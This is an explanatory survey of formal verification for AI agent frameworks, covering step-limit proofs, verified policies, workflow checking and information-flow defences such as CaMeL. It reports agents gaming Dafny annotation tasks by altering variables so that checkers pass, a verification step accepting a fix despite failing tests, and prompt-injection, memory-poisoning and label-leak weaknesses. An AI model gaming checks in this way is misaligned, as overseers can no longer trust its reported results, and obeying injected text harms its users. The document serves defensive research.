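# Formal verification of agentic software frameworks: what has been proved and how far it reaches deployed systems

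## What an agent framework is and what a software proof establishes

A language model only produces text. An agentic framework, also called a harness, is the software around the model that turns this text into actions. It sends the model a prompt, reads the reply, runs any tools the reply requests and keeps a record of the conversation. Examples include LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK and the harness inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to establish that a piece of software, or a mathematical model of it, meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the software must do or must never do.

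No current method can prove in this way how a large language model will behave. The framework, however, is conventional code with variables, branches and loops, and computer scientists have been proving properties of such code for decades. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, build on this difference by verifying the framework while allowing the model to output anything. How much such a proof is worth depends on exactly what it covers and whether that is the same software that runs.

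### One small agent, step by step

Suppose an agent reads files in the folder `/work` and may call two tools, one that counts words and one that searches text. It may take at most 20 steps. A user asks which notes in the folder mention the March budget.

The framework sends the model a prompt containing the question and a description of the tools. The model returns a request to read `/work/notes/march.txt`. This request is only text, so no file has been opened yet. The framework parses the text into a structured request, checks that the path is inside `/work`, opens the file, appends the contents to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns an answer instead of a request. If the request had been for `/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa`, a private key outside the folder, the check would have failed and the framework would have sent the model an error message.

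Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex CLI. A tool request is a record with a type, the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier. In Bolin's example, the tool is the shell and the arguments contain the command `cat README.md`. Codex runs the command, writes a second record with the same identifier and the command's output, and includes both records in the next query. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user.

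The dispatch loop is the part of the framework that takes the model's chosen action, decides what happens and moves to the next step. The action type is the fixed set of typed requests that the model can pass to the loop. The small agent's action type has three members: read the file at some path, call a named tool with some argument, or finish with an answer. The model's text becomes an action only if it fits one of these.

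The sandbox is the layer below the framework. Products such as Docker, Firecracker and Bubblewrap confine the agent's process and limit the files and network connections it can reach. The operating system's kernel, below the sandbox, performs the file read. These lower layers work with less information than the framework has. The sandbox can keep the whole process away from the private key, but it cannot distinguish a permitted tool from a forbidden one if both make the same system calls. A check in the framework does not help once an attacker has compromised a layer below it. Moon and Varshney point to Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade before its disclosure in April 2026 and that gave an attacker higher privileges than the system had granted.

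It is also easy to misjudge what a layer covers. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from MCP servers (the Model Context Protocol is a standard way to plug outside tools into an agent) run outside that sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

### Contracts and proof obligations

Deductive verification means proving, through a machine-checked logical derivation, that a program or model meets its specification for all inputs. It usually starts with a contract for each piece of code, consisting of a precondition that must be true before the code runs and a postcondition that must be true when it returns. For the small agent's file reader, the precondition might be that the path lies inside `/work`, and the postcondition that the returned text is the file's content. Whoever calls the file reader must ensure that the precondition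 holds, and whoever writes it may assume the precondition but must ensure the postcondition.

The tutorial for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, includes a method that takes two integers, *x* and *y*, and returns *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. Its postcondition is that *x* − *y* < *x* < *x* + *y*. Dafny rejects the method because *y* may be zero or negative, but accepts it once the precondition 0 < *y* is added. Dafny checks the method without running it. It derives a formula from the method's body and contract, then tries to prove that the formula is true for all integers.

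Such a formula is called a proof obligation. According to *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a verifier's result is either a guarantee that the program meets its specification on every run, or a list of the obligations that it failed to discharge, meaning to prove. An undischarged obligation may mean that the code and the specification disagree, or that the tool failed to find a proof that exists, so it does not prove that there is a bug. According to the tutorial, it can be hard to work out which explanation applies.

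When Dafny checks a caller, it uses the called method's contract and ignores its body. This keeps proofs manageable and provides a way to handle a language model. A method with no body and no postcondition may return any value of its type, so the caller's proof must hold for every such value. Moon and Varshney used a method of this kind, called a havoc oracle, in place of the model when they verified PocketFlow, a minimalist framework.

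### Proving that the agent respects its step limit

Loops need one more idea, because a verifier cannot tell in advance how many times a program will go round. The programmer supplies an invariant: a statement that is true when the loop begins and true again after every pass. In outline, the small agent's loop is three lines long, with `done` false at the start:

```
steps := 0;
while steps < max_steps and not done
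  { done := Handle(AskModel()); steps := steps + 1; }
```

The claim is that `steps <= max_steps` is an invariant. The proof is short if we assume that `max_steps` is a non-negative integer and that neither `AskModel` nor `Handle` changes `steps` or `max_steps`.

1. On entry, `steps` is 0, and 0 is at most `max_steps`.
2. The body runs only when `steps < max_steps`. Both are whole numbers, so `steps + 1` is at most `max_steps`, and `steps + 1` is the new value.
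3. Leaving the loop changes neither number, so the limit still holds afterwards, whether the model finished early or ran out of steps.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the same obligations for any loop in Dafny. The invariant must hold initially, each iteration must preserve it, and the invariant and the negated loop condition must together imply the postcondition.

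The proof does not depend on the model's reply. `AskModel` could return a sensible request, nonsense or a carefully planned attack, and `steps` would still go up by one. This is why a proof about a framework can hold for every model. The proof does need the assumption about `Handle`, because if some tool could write to the framework's memory and reset the counter, the preservation step would fail. Verifiers address this with frame conditions, which list what a piece of code may change.

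If a programmer writes `<=` instead of `<` in the loop condition, the body runs once more when `steps = max_steps`, and the counter exceeds its limit. The preservation obligation is then false, so the verifier cannot prove it. The programmer must also choose the invariant carefully. `steps < max_steps` fails on the last permitted pass, and `0 <= steps` holds after every pass but is too weak to prove the limit.

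An invariant also does not show that a loop ends. A loop with an empty body preserves its invariants but runs forever. To prove termination, Dafny requires a quantity that decreases with each pass and cannot decrease forever, here `max_steps - steps`. The proof still assumes that `AskModel` returns, so a network request that hangs will stall the agent without breaking the step limit.

Moon and Varshney proved the same bound on the step counter for their model of PocketFlow. They also proved two other invariants: every recorded file read lies under the workspace root, and every recorded tool call names a tool on the allowlist. The reasoning is similar. The list of recorded reads starts empty, and each step either appends a path that passed the check or appends nothing.

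### The proof tools

Dafny and Verus are two of the four tools that come up repeatedly in work on agents. Dafny's reference manual describes it as an imperative, sequential language with specifications built in. An automated solver, Z3, does most of the proving, and the compiler removes the specifications and produces code in ordinary languages. Because Dafny is sequential, proving something about parallel tool calls requires modeling their interleaving explicitly. Lattuada, Hance and colleagues explain in *Verus* that their tool does a similar job for a subset of Rust, and that programmers write the specifications and proofs in Rust itself.

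Lean is both an interactive theorem prover and a functional programming language. The user builds a proof with the help of automation, and a minimal kernel checks the finished proof, so a bug in the automation cannot make a false theorem pass. Rocq, known until recently as Coq, works similarly and has its own small kernel. It can extract programs to OCaml, Haskell or Scheme.

### Testing, model checking and runtime monitoring

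The step counter also shows how deductive proof differs from testing. A tester would replace the language model with a script that requests files forever, set the limit to 20 and check whether the agent stops at 20. This would catch the `<=` bug, but a test suite in which every conversation finishes in five steps would miss it. Unlike a proof about a mathematical model of the program, a test runs the real program, including its parser, libraries and operating system.

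Model checking automatically explores the states of a usually finite model and looks for one that violates the property. With a limit of 20 and a flag for "done", the counter has at most 42 states, and a model checker can visit all of them. If it finds a violation, it can print the steps that led to it, which helps with debugging. But the result covers only a limit of 20, while the hand proof holds for any limit. The number of states also grows quickly. Recording which of ten files the agent has already read raises the maximum from 42 to 43,008.

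A runtime monitor checks a single run as it happens and blocks actions that break a rule. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and judged monitoring to be the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents, though its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. In one study they report, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by tool-using agents, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues want to see this study replicated.

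The small agent's path check is also a runtime monitor, which decides whether to allow each file read. Deductive verification can complement it by proving that, within the code the proof covers, no execution path through the dispatch loop reaches a file read without passing the check.

### Safety properties, refinement and the trusted base

Most properties proved about frameworks are safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. Any violation shows up within a finite part of a run. Dantas and colleagues define these properties in temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "until", over the finite trace that an agent's plan produces. The rules can cover the order of actions as well as single actions, for example by requiring authentication before data access. "The agent eventually answers the user" is not a safety property, because no finite part of a run can rule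 out a later answer. A safety proof is not evidence that an agent does its job or that its answers are true. For example, an agent that refuses every request satisfies "never reads outside `/work`" but does nothing useful.

Real frameworks have details that complicate a proof. Codex, for instance, replaces its conversation history with a shorter version when the history grows too long. Refinement is the standard way to keep such details out of the main proof. One first proves the safety property for a simple abstract system, which might have only a step counter and a list of files read. One then proves that the detailed, concrete system does only what the abstract one permits.

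In Moon and Varshney's version, this requires a relation between abstract and concrete states. It must hold between the two initial states. Whenever an abstract and a concrete state are related, every step the concrete system can take must have a matching abstract step, with the same action and a related outside effect, that leads to related states again. Moon and Varshney call a modelled outside effect, such as a file read or a tool call, a boundary event. A concrete step with no counterpart in the simple system, such as a rejected action, can match an abstract step that does nothing. By induction, every concrete run then has an abstract counterpart. If an abstract step is safe, the concrete step it matches must also be safe.

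Every proof leaves something over. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. Even a theorem in Lean, with its tiny kernel, means what its author hopes only if the formal statement matches the intention and no unsound axiom has slipped in, as Lean's manual warns. Running a compiled program adds the compiler to the list. For the deployed version of PocketFlow, Moon and Varshney trust:

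- the policy itself
- the mappings between abstract and concrete states and events
- the Dafny verifier and compiler
- the code that parses the model's raw output and passes typed actions to the verified loop
- effect exclusivity, the assumption that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the verified interface.

The approach is attractive because the proof does not depend on the model, its prompt or its training. But a deployed system can still fail even when the proof is valid, if an effect bypasses the interface or the policy does not express what its writers meant.

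### Five questions to ask of a verification claim

"Formally verified" can describe very different achievements, and these questions help to tell them apart.

1. Which code or model does the proof cover? It may be the dispatch loop in production, a rewritten version of it, or a diagram of the workflow. A proof about the small agent's path check does not extend to its parser.
2. How does the proof represent the language model? If the stand-in may return any value of the action type, the result holds for every model. If it may return only well-behaved requests, the result depends on the model behaving well.
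3. What property did the authors prove? It is worth reading the formal statement and not only its name. A rule that every path must begin with `/work` admits `/work/../home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa`, which leads straight out of the folder. A rule about recorded reads is vacuous, meaning true only because the thing it concerns never occurs, if the model records no reads.
4. What connects the proof to the running program? The authors may have compiled the program from the verified source, proved a refinement down to the production code, or compared the two by differential testing, which runs both on the same inputs. Sometimes there is no connection beyond a resemblance.
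5. What do the authors assume? Effect exclusivity deserves particular suspicion. If the small agent's word-counting tool can run arbitrary scripts, it can open the private key on its own, and the proof about the dispatch loop will still be correct.

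## Identifying what a proof covers: policies, programs and workflow graphs

Most systems that researchers describe as verifying agents prove properties of a policy function that the framework consults, a program that a language model wrote, the record of a finished run, or a graph of the workflow. These are worth verifying, but the proofs don't cover the framework itself, including its dispatch loop, so they don't show that the software carrying out the agent's actions behaves as intended.

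### Proving a policy function

The rule that decides whether to allow an action is a natural place to start, because it is small and returns a simple answer. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes such rules from plain-language requests, proves properties of them and checks actions against them while the agent runs.

Suppose a company asks that its agent never send email to addresses outside the company. A language model writes a Python function that returns allow or deny, and it lists the arguments the function needs, such as the recipients. A language model also writes the function's contract. VeriGuard then refines the function and the contract in three stages.

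1. Validation: a model looks for ambiguities in the request and puts questions to the user, for example whether a subsidiary counts as part of the company. If no user is available, the system picks the most plausible reading.
2. Testing: the system generates unit tests and revises the function until it passes them or reaches a limit on attempts.
3. Verification: Nagini, a static verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function meets its contract. If it cannot, VeriGuard returns the error or counterexample to the model for another attempt.

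Nagini tries to prove the statement {C_pre} *p* {C_post}, which means that if the precondition C_pre is true when the policy function *p* starts, *p* finishes with the postcondition C_post true. For the email rule, C_post might be that *p* returns allow only if every recipient in its list has a company address.

A proof may mean little if the contract is weak. After a failed attempt, the model may change the contract instead of the code, and a weaker contract is easier to prove. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can get the constraints wrong and that the user has to check them by hand. The loop also stops after a fixed number of rounds, even without a proof, so anyone relying on a particular policy should check whether it passed verification.

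The larger gap appears at run time, when VeriGuard intercepts each proposed action and has to fill in the function's arguments before calling it. The agent's data may be unstructured, so another language model reads the text and extracts the arguments. The prompt for writing policies includes an example of this extraction. The text is a request to email two people, one identified by address and the other only by name. The expected output lists two addresses, but the second appears nowhere in the text.

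If both addresses are in the company's domain, the verified function correctly allows the message. Whether the message goes to the second address depends on how the mail tool resolves the name. The proof holds for the arguments the function receives, but it doesn't show that those arguments match the action the framework is about to take. If the tool call already has a field for recipients, ordinary code could copy it and avoid the problem. Miculicich and colleagues chose a language model because they wanted more flexibility than fixed preprocessing code allows.

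VeriGuard was tested on Agent Security Bench, which attacks agents through direct and indirect prompt injection (hostile instructions placed in the user's request or in material the agent reads), poisoned memory and backdoors in the agent's plans. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, attacks succeeded 51.9% of the time on average without a defence and never with VeriGuard.

This result is hard to attribute to the proof, however. A simpler baseline, which asked a language model whether each action complied with the policy, also reduced attack success to zero on all four models. Agents did complete more of their tasks with VeriGuard than with this baseline, by 12.5 to 23.1 percentage points depending on the model. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added formal verification. A proof could still matter for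 inputs that the tests and the benchmark leave out, but this experiment does not measure that.

Verified policies were also sometimes wrong. On Mind2Web-SC, a benchmark of rules about what particular users may do on the web, the rules permitted between 5% and 9% of the actions that VeriGuard blocked. With two of the three models tested, VeriGuard failed to block about 1% of violations. A wrong contract or a wrong extraction could have caused these errors, and Nagini's proofs cover neither.

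The most telling experiment varied how the framework responded to detected policy violations. Stopping the task prevented every attack, but the agents completed no tasks. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan let 11.9% of attacks succeed on average, and 33.3% of indirect prompt injections. Sending the same message and also blocking the offending tool call prevented every attack, and agents completed 63.3% of their tasks. The three versions used the same method to produce the policy and differed only in the unverified software around it.

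### Proving a generated agent program

Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, prove properties of a whole agent program, including its calls to a language model. In the self-evolving agents they study, a planner model writes a program that calls other models and tools, and further training then adjusts those other models. A proof that relied on those models' current parameters would no longer apply after the next round of training, so their proof has to hold for all parameter values.

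The user supplies a precondition Φ on the program's input and a postcondition Ψ relating the input to the output. A program *f* is acceptable only if, for every input *x*, Φ(*x*) implies Ψ(*x*, *f*(*x*)). SEVerA searches the acceptable programs for the one with the highest average reward on a set of training examples.

Each model call inside the program sits in a wrapper that Banerjee and colleagues call a Formally Guarded Generative Model. In outline, with an illustrative limit of *K* attempts, a guarded call looks like this:

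```
repeat up to K times
  { y := Model(Prompt(x)); if Check(x, y) then return y; }
return Fallback(x);
```

Under the contract, the returned value always passes `Check`. The call returns either a model output that has passed the check or the result of `Fallback`, ordinary code that the verifier has already proved to meet the same contract. The model's parameters do not appear in this argument, so retraining cannot invalidate it. Training can only change how often the model's output passes the check and how useful its answers are.

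Dafny then tries to prove that the whole program satisfies Ψ, using the contracts of the guarded calls. If the proof fails, SEVerA sends the error back to the planner, which writes another program. Programs that pass go on to the training stage.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which customer-service agents resolve requests by calling tools while following company policy. They cite earlier work in which unconstrained agents broke such policies in 68–76% of interactions. SEVerA's airline agent, which used the small open model Qwen3-8B, passed 52.6% of the tasks with no policy violations. Banerjee and colleagues report that this was better than Agent-C, an earlier constrained agent, running on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

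The theorem predicts zero violations, so the pass rate is more informative. The theorem depends on the checker. For τ²-bench, SEVerA uses the checker from Agent-C, which has a language for rules such as "authenticate the customer before opening their records". Banerjee, Xu and Singh explain in an earlier version of the paper that Agent-C translates these rules into temporal logic. Before each tool call runs, an SMT solver (an automatic prover for logical formulas that can include arithmetic) checks it against earlier calls.

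SEVerA treats this checker as trusted. If the checker has a bug, or if someone left out one of the airline's rules, the agent can break the real policy while the proof remains valid. Banerjee and colleagues also found many programs that met the specification but earned very little reward.

Another of their tasks shows why the choice of checker matters. Researchers had asked agents to add loop invariants and other annotations to Dafny programs so that the programs would verify. Some agents cheated by changing the starting values of variables, which made the programs easier to prove, and checkers that compared program text missed the changes. SEVerA's postcondition instead requires the syntax trees of the original and annotated programs to match, except for the annotations. With this contract, its agent verified 97.0% of the programs in HumanEvalDafny, compared with 86.9% for the best baseline.

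SEVerA's theorem comes closer to a framework proof than VeriGuard's because it covers the control flow of the generated program and holds whatever the model returns. But the program is specific to one task, and the tools it calls and the software that executes it remain in the trusted base.

### Checking facts about a finished run

Verification can also happen after the agent has acted. *FormalJudge* (2026) describes a way to judge whether a trajectory, the recorded sequence of an agent's steps, satisfied a set of constraints. It separates understanding the events from applying the rules, whereas a language model asked for a single overall verdict would have to do both at once.

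It first breaks the question into atomic facts. Each must have a yes-or-no answer, be directly observable in the trajectory and depend on only a small part of it. Ordinary code reads the facts available as structured data, such as numbers and JSON fields. A language model answers the remaining questions, and Dafny combines the answers.

Suppose an agent handles refunds, and the policy requires that it confirm the customer's identity and that the refund be at most $500 unless a manager approved it. Code can read the amount from the payment record. A language model might have to decide from the conversation whether the manager's message amounted to approval. The policy then becomes a formula:

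identity confirmed ∧ (amount ≤ 500 ∨ manager approved)

Dafny passes this formula to an SMT solver. The solver will not skip a condition or confuse "and" with "or", mistakes a language model can make when the rules are long.

The solver cannot check the facts it is given. If the model misreads "let me look into it" as approval, Dafny will prove that a $5,000 refund complied with the policy. When a verdict depends on ten answers from the model, all ten will be correct only about 82% of the time, even if each is independently correct 98% of the time. Reading structured fields with ordinary code reduces the number of answers that have to come from the model.

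The result also applies only to the trajectory that FormalJudge examined, so it doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave in its next run. By the time FormalJudge rejects a completed run, the agent has already paid the refund.

### Contracts between workflow steps

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) verifies a workflow before it runs. Its workflows are explicit plans in which each step has a natural-language instruction and a list of the variables it reads and writes. Its Lean library, FormalAgentLib, has three layers.

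The first layer checks structure and can detect, for instance, that a step reads a variable no earlier step could have supplied. In one example, four parallel branches save search results and a later step is meant to merge them. The merging step cannot read the results because the workflow lacks a step to pass them out of the branches.

The second layer checks meaning, as far as the contracts capture it. Every step has a precondition and a postcondition made of predicates such as "this variable is valid JSON" or "this variable has these fields". In practice, a language model writes these annotations from the instructions. FormalAgentLib then checks that earlier steps establish everything each step's precondition requires. Some predicates apply to the whole workflow, such as a requirement to judge the options in a multiple-choice question independently.

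The third layer checks what happened in a particular run. Lean evaluates the predicates it can compute, Python programs check others, and a language model assesses those written only in natural language. Of the 1,460 predicate annotations in the workflows that Wang and colleagues evaluated, 158 needed a language model.

Proofs in the second layer depend on an assumption called LLMExec. It states that if the facts that hold before a step satisfy the step's precondition, then running the model on that step *can* produce a new set of facts that satisfies its postcondition. Wang and colleagues justify this by pointing out that language models usually handle short tasks well.

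### A two-step workflow, and what happens when the model breaks its contract

One of Wang and colleagues' examples answers questions about a research paper. Its last two steps find evidence and write the answer, and their contracts look roughly like this:

```
find_evidence   reads:  paper, keywords
                writes: evidence_pack = { snippets: [ { text, source } ] }

compose_answer  reads:  evidence_pack = { passages: [ { quote, page } ], summary }
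                writes: final_answer
```

The first layer accepts these steps because `find_evidence` writes `evidence_pack` before `compose_answer` reads it. The second layer rejects them because `compose_answer` needs a list called `passages` and a summary, and no earlier step produces either. The developer can find this mistake without running the agent.

Suppose the developer fixes it by making `compose_answer` read `snippets`, with the fields `text` and `source`. The proof now goes through in three moves.

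1. The paper and keywords are available, so the precondition of `find_evidence` holds.
2. By LLMExec, the model can then produce an `evidence_pack` with the promised fields. These are exactly the fields that `compose_answer` requires, so its precondition holds too.
3. By LLMExec again, the model can produce a final answer.

Suppose that in a real run the model responds to the first step with prose instead of JSON. The theorem is still true, but it does not apply to this run because its assumption has failed. Unless the workflow engine rejects the malformed data, the second step runs without usable evidence, and the model may still write a confident answer. By examining the trajectory later, the third layer can establish that `evidence_pack` was not valid JSON and trace the failure to `find_evidence`, but it does not prevent the failure.

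An invented quotation would be harder to catch. The instruction for `find_evidence` requires every snippet to appear word for word in the paper, but the contract in the verifier's printed output requires only that `evidence_pack` be non-empty, valid JSON with the right fields. A fabricated quotation in the `text` field meets all three conditions. A simple program could check whether each snippet occurs in the paper, but someone has to add that condition to the contract.

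Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they ran a verified workflow on a bug in Django, a Python web framework. GPT-5.2 fixed a surface symptom and missed the root cause. The step that checked the fix then accepted it even though some tests were still failing. The third layer traced the failure to that step. With a revised instruction to follow the full chain of errors and run the relevant tests, the model produced a correct fix on the next attempt.

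In Lean, Wang and colleagues declare LLMExec as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof. The axiom as printed states that, for every step whose precondition holds, there is *some* state that satisfies the postcondition. Because it does not mention the model's output, it is true whenever the postcondition is achievable, regardless of what the model does. It is false if the postcondition is contradictory.

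The axiom covers every definable step, including one with no precondition and the postcondition `False`. Applying the axiom to that step yields a contradiction, from which Lean can prove any statement. This does not make the reported workflow checks wrong, since the printed output shows the checker comparing required predicates with available ones, which does not exploit the contradiction. But a theorem that uses this axiom needs scrutiny beyond Lean's acceptance of its proof.

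Moon and Varshney's safety property must hold for every action their havoc oracle can return. By contrast, LLMExec requires only that a good output exists, so Lean4Agent can show that a workflow's steps fit together but not that an agent following the workflow will stay within any limits.

### Do verified workflows perform better?

Wang and colleagues tested whether passing the second layer predicts success on real tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 generated 40 workflows. The researchers randomly selected three that passed verification and three that failed, then ran them with five models on 50 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The results below are from the later version of their paper.

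| Model | Solved with passing workflows | Solved with failing workflows | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.67% | 50.00% | 12.67 (5.33 to 20.67) |
| GLM-5 | 58.00% | 50.67% | 7.33 (0.67 to 14.00) |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 61.33% | 46.00% | 15.33 (6.00 to 24.67) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 60.00% | 32.67% | 27.33 (18.67 to 36.00) |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 49.33% | 38.00% | 11.33 (2.67 to 20.00) |
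| Average | 58.27% | 43.47% | 14.80 (10.00 to 19.60) |

Every model did better with the passing workflows. But each group had only three workflows, so one unusually good or bad workflow could account for much of the difference. The groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to the errors that Lean detected.

A second experiment is more convincing because it changed one workflow and kept the rest of the setup the same. The workflow had failed verification because its steps had no access to the results of earlier steps, even though their instructions referred to them. Wang and colleagues replaced these steps with ones that kept the conversation history. The workflow then passed verification, and the share of problems solved rose from 52% to 62% with GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% with GLM-5.

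They also used the third layer's diagnoses to rewrite workflows after failed attempts, a method they call LeanEvolve. This solved a further 7.47% of the SWE-bench problems on average. Part of that gain may come from the extra attempt at each problem and from the tests' error messages, which the rewriting could also use. A comparison on research-paper questions controls for this better. On 20 questions that each model had initially failed, rewriting with the formal diagnosis solved 7 percentage points more than rewriting without it.

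In this setting, "verified" partly means that a workflow follows rules about good design. In a separate check, 21 of 40 workflows for answering questions about research papers failed the second layer. When Wang and colleagues removed the predicates about the workflow as a whole, only eight still failed. Most of the rejections thus depended on the design rules, such as how to compare the answer options. Following such rules may well help an agent succeed, but they are not safety properties.

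### Searching the workflow graph

A workflow graph can also be analysed without assuming that the model performs its steps well. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) uses model checking to explore every path through the graph, including branches that a model that performs well would never take.

Agentproof builds its graphs automatically from four frameworks, which represent workflows in quite different ways. LangGraph has explicit nodes and edges. CrewAI has a list of tasks whose order depends on a setting. AutoGen describes which agent may speak after which, and Google ADK nests agents inside sequential, parallel and looping groups. Agentproof converts all of these into a graph with typed nodes, such as tool, language model, router and human, and then runs six structural checks:

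1. The entry node has a path to every exit.
2. Every node that the workflow can reach has a path to some exit, which rules out endless loops with no way out.
3. Every node other than an exit has an outgoing edge.
4. Every edge leaving a router is conditional.
5. The graph contains a human node.
6. Every tool node declares which tools it uses.

Xavier and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts email into urgent and normal messages. A developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal messages but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. The agent still handles urgent messages correctly, so a test that uses only those will pass. The third check finds the dead end immediately and prints the path that leads to it.

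The fifth check requires only that the graph contain a human node somewhere. A refund agent would pass if its branch for large refunds required human approval before payment but its other branch paid customers without approval. An optional, stricter check removes all the human nodes and searches again from the entry. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, some path to that tool avoids human review.

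The stricter check would reject the refund agent, but the company may want small refunds to go through without approval. The developer could create two tools, `pay_small` and `pay_large`, and mark only `pay_large` as sensitive, and the graph would then pass. But if a language model chooses the branch, it could send a $5,000 refund to `pay_small`, because the graph contains no amounts. `pay_small` itself has to enforce the limit, and Agentproof does not check whether it does.

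Agentproof can also check rules about order, such as "approval must come before payment". It converts the rule into a finite automaton, which tracks whether approval has happened, and then searches pairs of workflow nodes and automaton states. A graph with 100 nodes and a rule with three states give at most 300 pairs, so searching them all takes little compute. If the search reaches the payment node in the state "not yet approved", the path it took is a counterexample. The same automaton can monitor the agent at run time.

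Xavier and colleagues evaluated the tool on 18 workflows. They found structural defects in 27% (five workflows) and violations of a human-approval policy in 55% (ten workflows). They built the workflows themselves and caution that these figures reflect what the tool can detect, not how common such defects are in production. Checking took less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes.

The guarantee applies to the extracted graph, so it depends on the extractor. Xavier and colleagues define an extractor as correct if the graph contains every step and possible transition in the workflow and nothing else. They tested this but did not prove it. For LangGraph, the extractor classifies some nodes partly by name, so it might classify a node called `human_review` as a human node even if its code approves everything automatically. Some frameworks also let a workflow change while it runs, and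 the earlier result may not hold for the changed graph. Xavier and colleagues have not tested whether an attacker could design a harmful workflow that passes all six checks.

Other researchers apply temporal logic to models of agent architectures. AgentVerify model-checks properties of an agent's memory, tool calls and human approvals. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* defines 16 properties for a host agent, which coordinates other agents and tools, and 14 for the life cycle of a task. They include liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, as well as safety properties. These lists are a useful starting point for a specification, but to learn anything about a deployed system, someone would still have to show that its code behaves like the model the properties describe.

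### How the research is distributed

Dantas and colleagues surveyed the field more widely, searching six databases in May 2026 for work published since 2022. They followed PRISMA, a standard protocol for systematic reviews. After removing duplicates, they screened 71 records, read 47 in full and included 38. One reviewer did the original screening. Three authors later independently screened the results of a repeated search and agreed closely (Fleiss' κ of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement).

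Studies can be classified by stage (writing a specification, verifying a plan against it or enforcing it), by whether the check happens before, during or after execution, and by the formal basis of the method. This classification helps to distinguish systems with similar names. AgentSpec enforces rules while the agent runs, whereas AgentVerify checks a model of the agent in advance. VeriGuard proves its policy before execution and enforces it during execution.

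The quality of the evidence is uneven. Dantas and colleagues rated six of the 38 studies at low risk of bias, 14 at moderate risk and 12 at high risk, and judged the rating inapplicable to the other six. They describe the low-risk studies as large benchmark papers, which measure how agents behave but don't prove anything about them. AgentSpec is in the moderate-risk group. AgentVerify is in the high-risk group, along with other studies that had thin evaluations or claimed effectiveness without supporting numbers. The survey gives seven of the field's nine main empirical claims its lowest grade for certainty.

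The survey is less informative about proofs of framework code. It defines verification as determining whether an agent's plan satisfies a property, and its eight main search strings cover topics such as agent plans, runtime monitoring, temporal logic and translating natural language into specifications. None of them targets the dispatch loop or the rest of the framework, although a supplementary search included systems based on Dafny. The survey could therefore omit a proof about a framework that is directly relevant to agent safety.

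## Identifying what a proof covers: information flow, permissions and memory

An agent can call a permitted tool with well-formed arguments and still do what an attacker wants, because the attacker's text influenced the call. Information-flow control deals with this by tracking where data came from and what it has affected. Some researchers have proved that an agent language or a memory system limits this influence, and others have proved limits on the agent's actions.

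### Tracking the influence of untrusted text

Suppose Alice asks her agent to remind Bob about a meeting, and the agent has to find Bob's address in his last email. Alice's request has the label T, for trusted, and the email has U, for untrusted, because anyone could have written it. Trusted data may flow into untrusted data, written T ⊑ U, but not the reverse. A value computed from both gets the label U.

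Suppose an attacker has added a line to the email requesting a cancellation instead of a reminder. If the agent puts the email in the same conversation as Alice's request, the model's reply depends on both and gets the label U. A mail tool that accepts only trusted subjects and bodies will reject the message, even if the model ignored the added line and wrote the reminder.

Labels also have to reflect the data that a program uses to choose between branches. A program might set a priority to 1 if an email contains the word "urgent" and to 0 otherwise. Both numbers come from the trusted program, but the email determines which one the program uses. An interpreter can track this with a program-counter label, which records what influenced the current branch and applies to every value the branch produces.

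The property that these labels should guarantee is noninterference: changing the untrusted input must not change the trusted output. For a deterministic program with trusted input *t*, untrusted input *u* and trusted output *f*, this means that

*f*(*t*, *u*) = *f*(*t*, *u*′) for all *t*, *u* and *u*′.

The same definition protects secrets if we replace "untrusted" with "secret" and "trusted" with "public".

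Noninterference compares two runs, so no single run can violate it, and it is therefore not a safety property in the sense used earlier. A log can show that Bob received a reminder, but not what he would have received if his email had been different. Label checks apply a stricter rule that an interpreter can enforce within one run, but someone has to prove that the rule implies noninterference.

### CaMeL's interpreter and its missing proof

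CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model processes untrusted data but cannot call tools. In Alice's case, the privileged model would write the reminder itself, and the quarantined model would only extract Bob's address.

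CaMeL's interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks these tags against a policy when the program calls a tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with a sandbox that permits outgoing email, where an injected prompt can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL can reject that message because of where its contents came from.

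None of CaMeL's guarantees has a machine-checked proof. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out that the CaMeL paper describes a correctness property but does not prove it, and that only the Python implementation defines the rules for tags. Python's dynamic typing, exceptions and reflection make programs hard to analyse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditionals.

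Garby and colleagues found errors in CaMeL that a proof should rule out. When a program inserted an untrusted value into a string literal, CaMeL treated the result as trusted. Another flaw let a program leak secrets one bit at a time, without limit. CaMeL's retry loop also runs outside the interpreter, so each new attempt starts with clean labels even though it depends on error messages from the last one. CaMeL censors those messages to reduce the risk, but without a formal guarantee.

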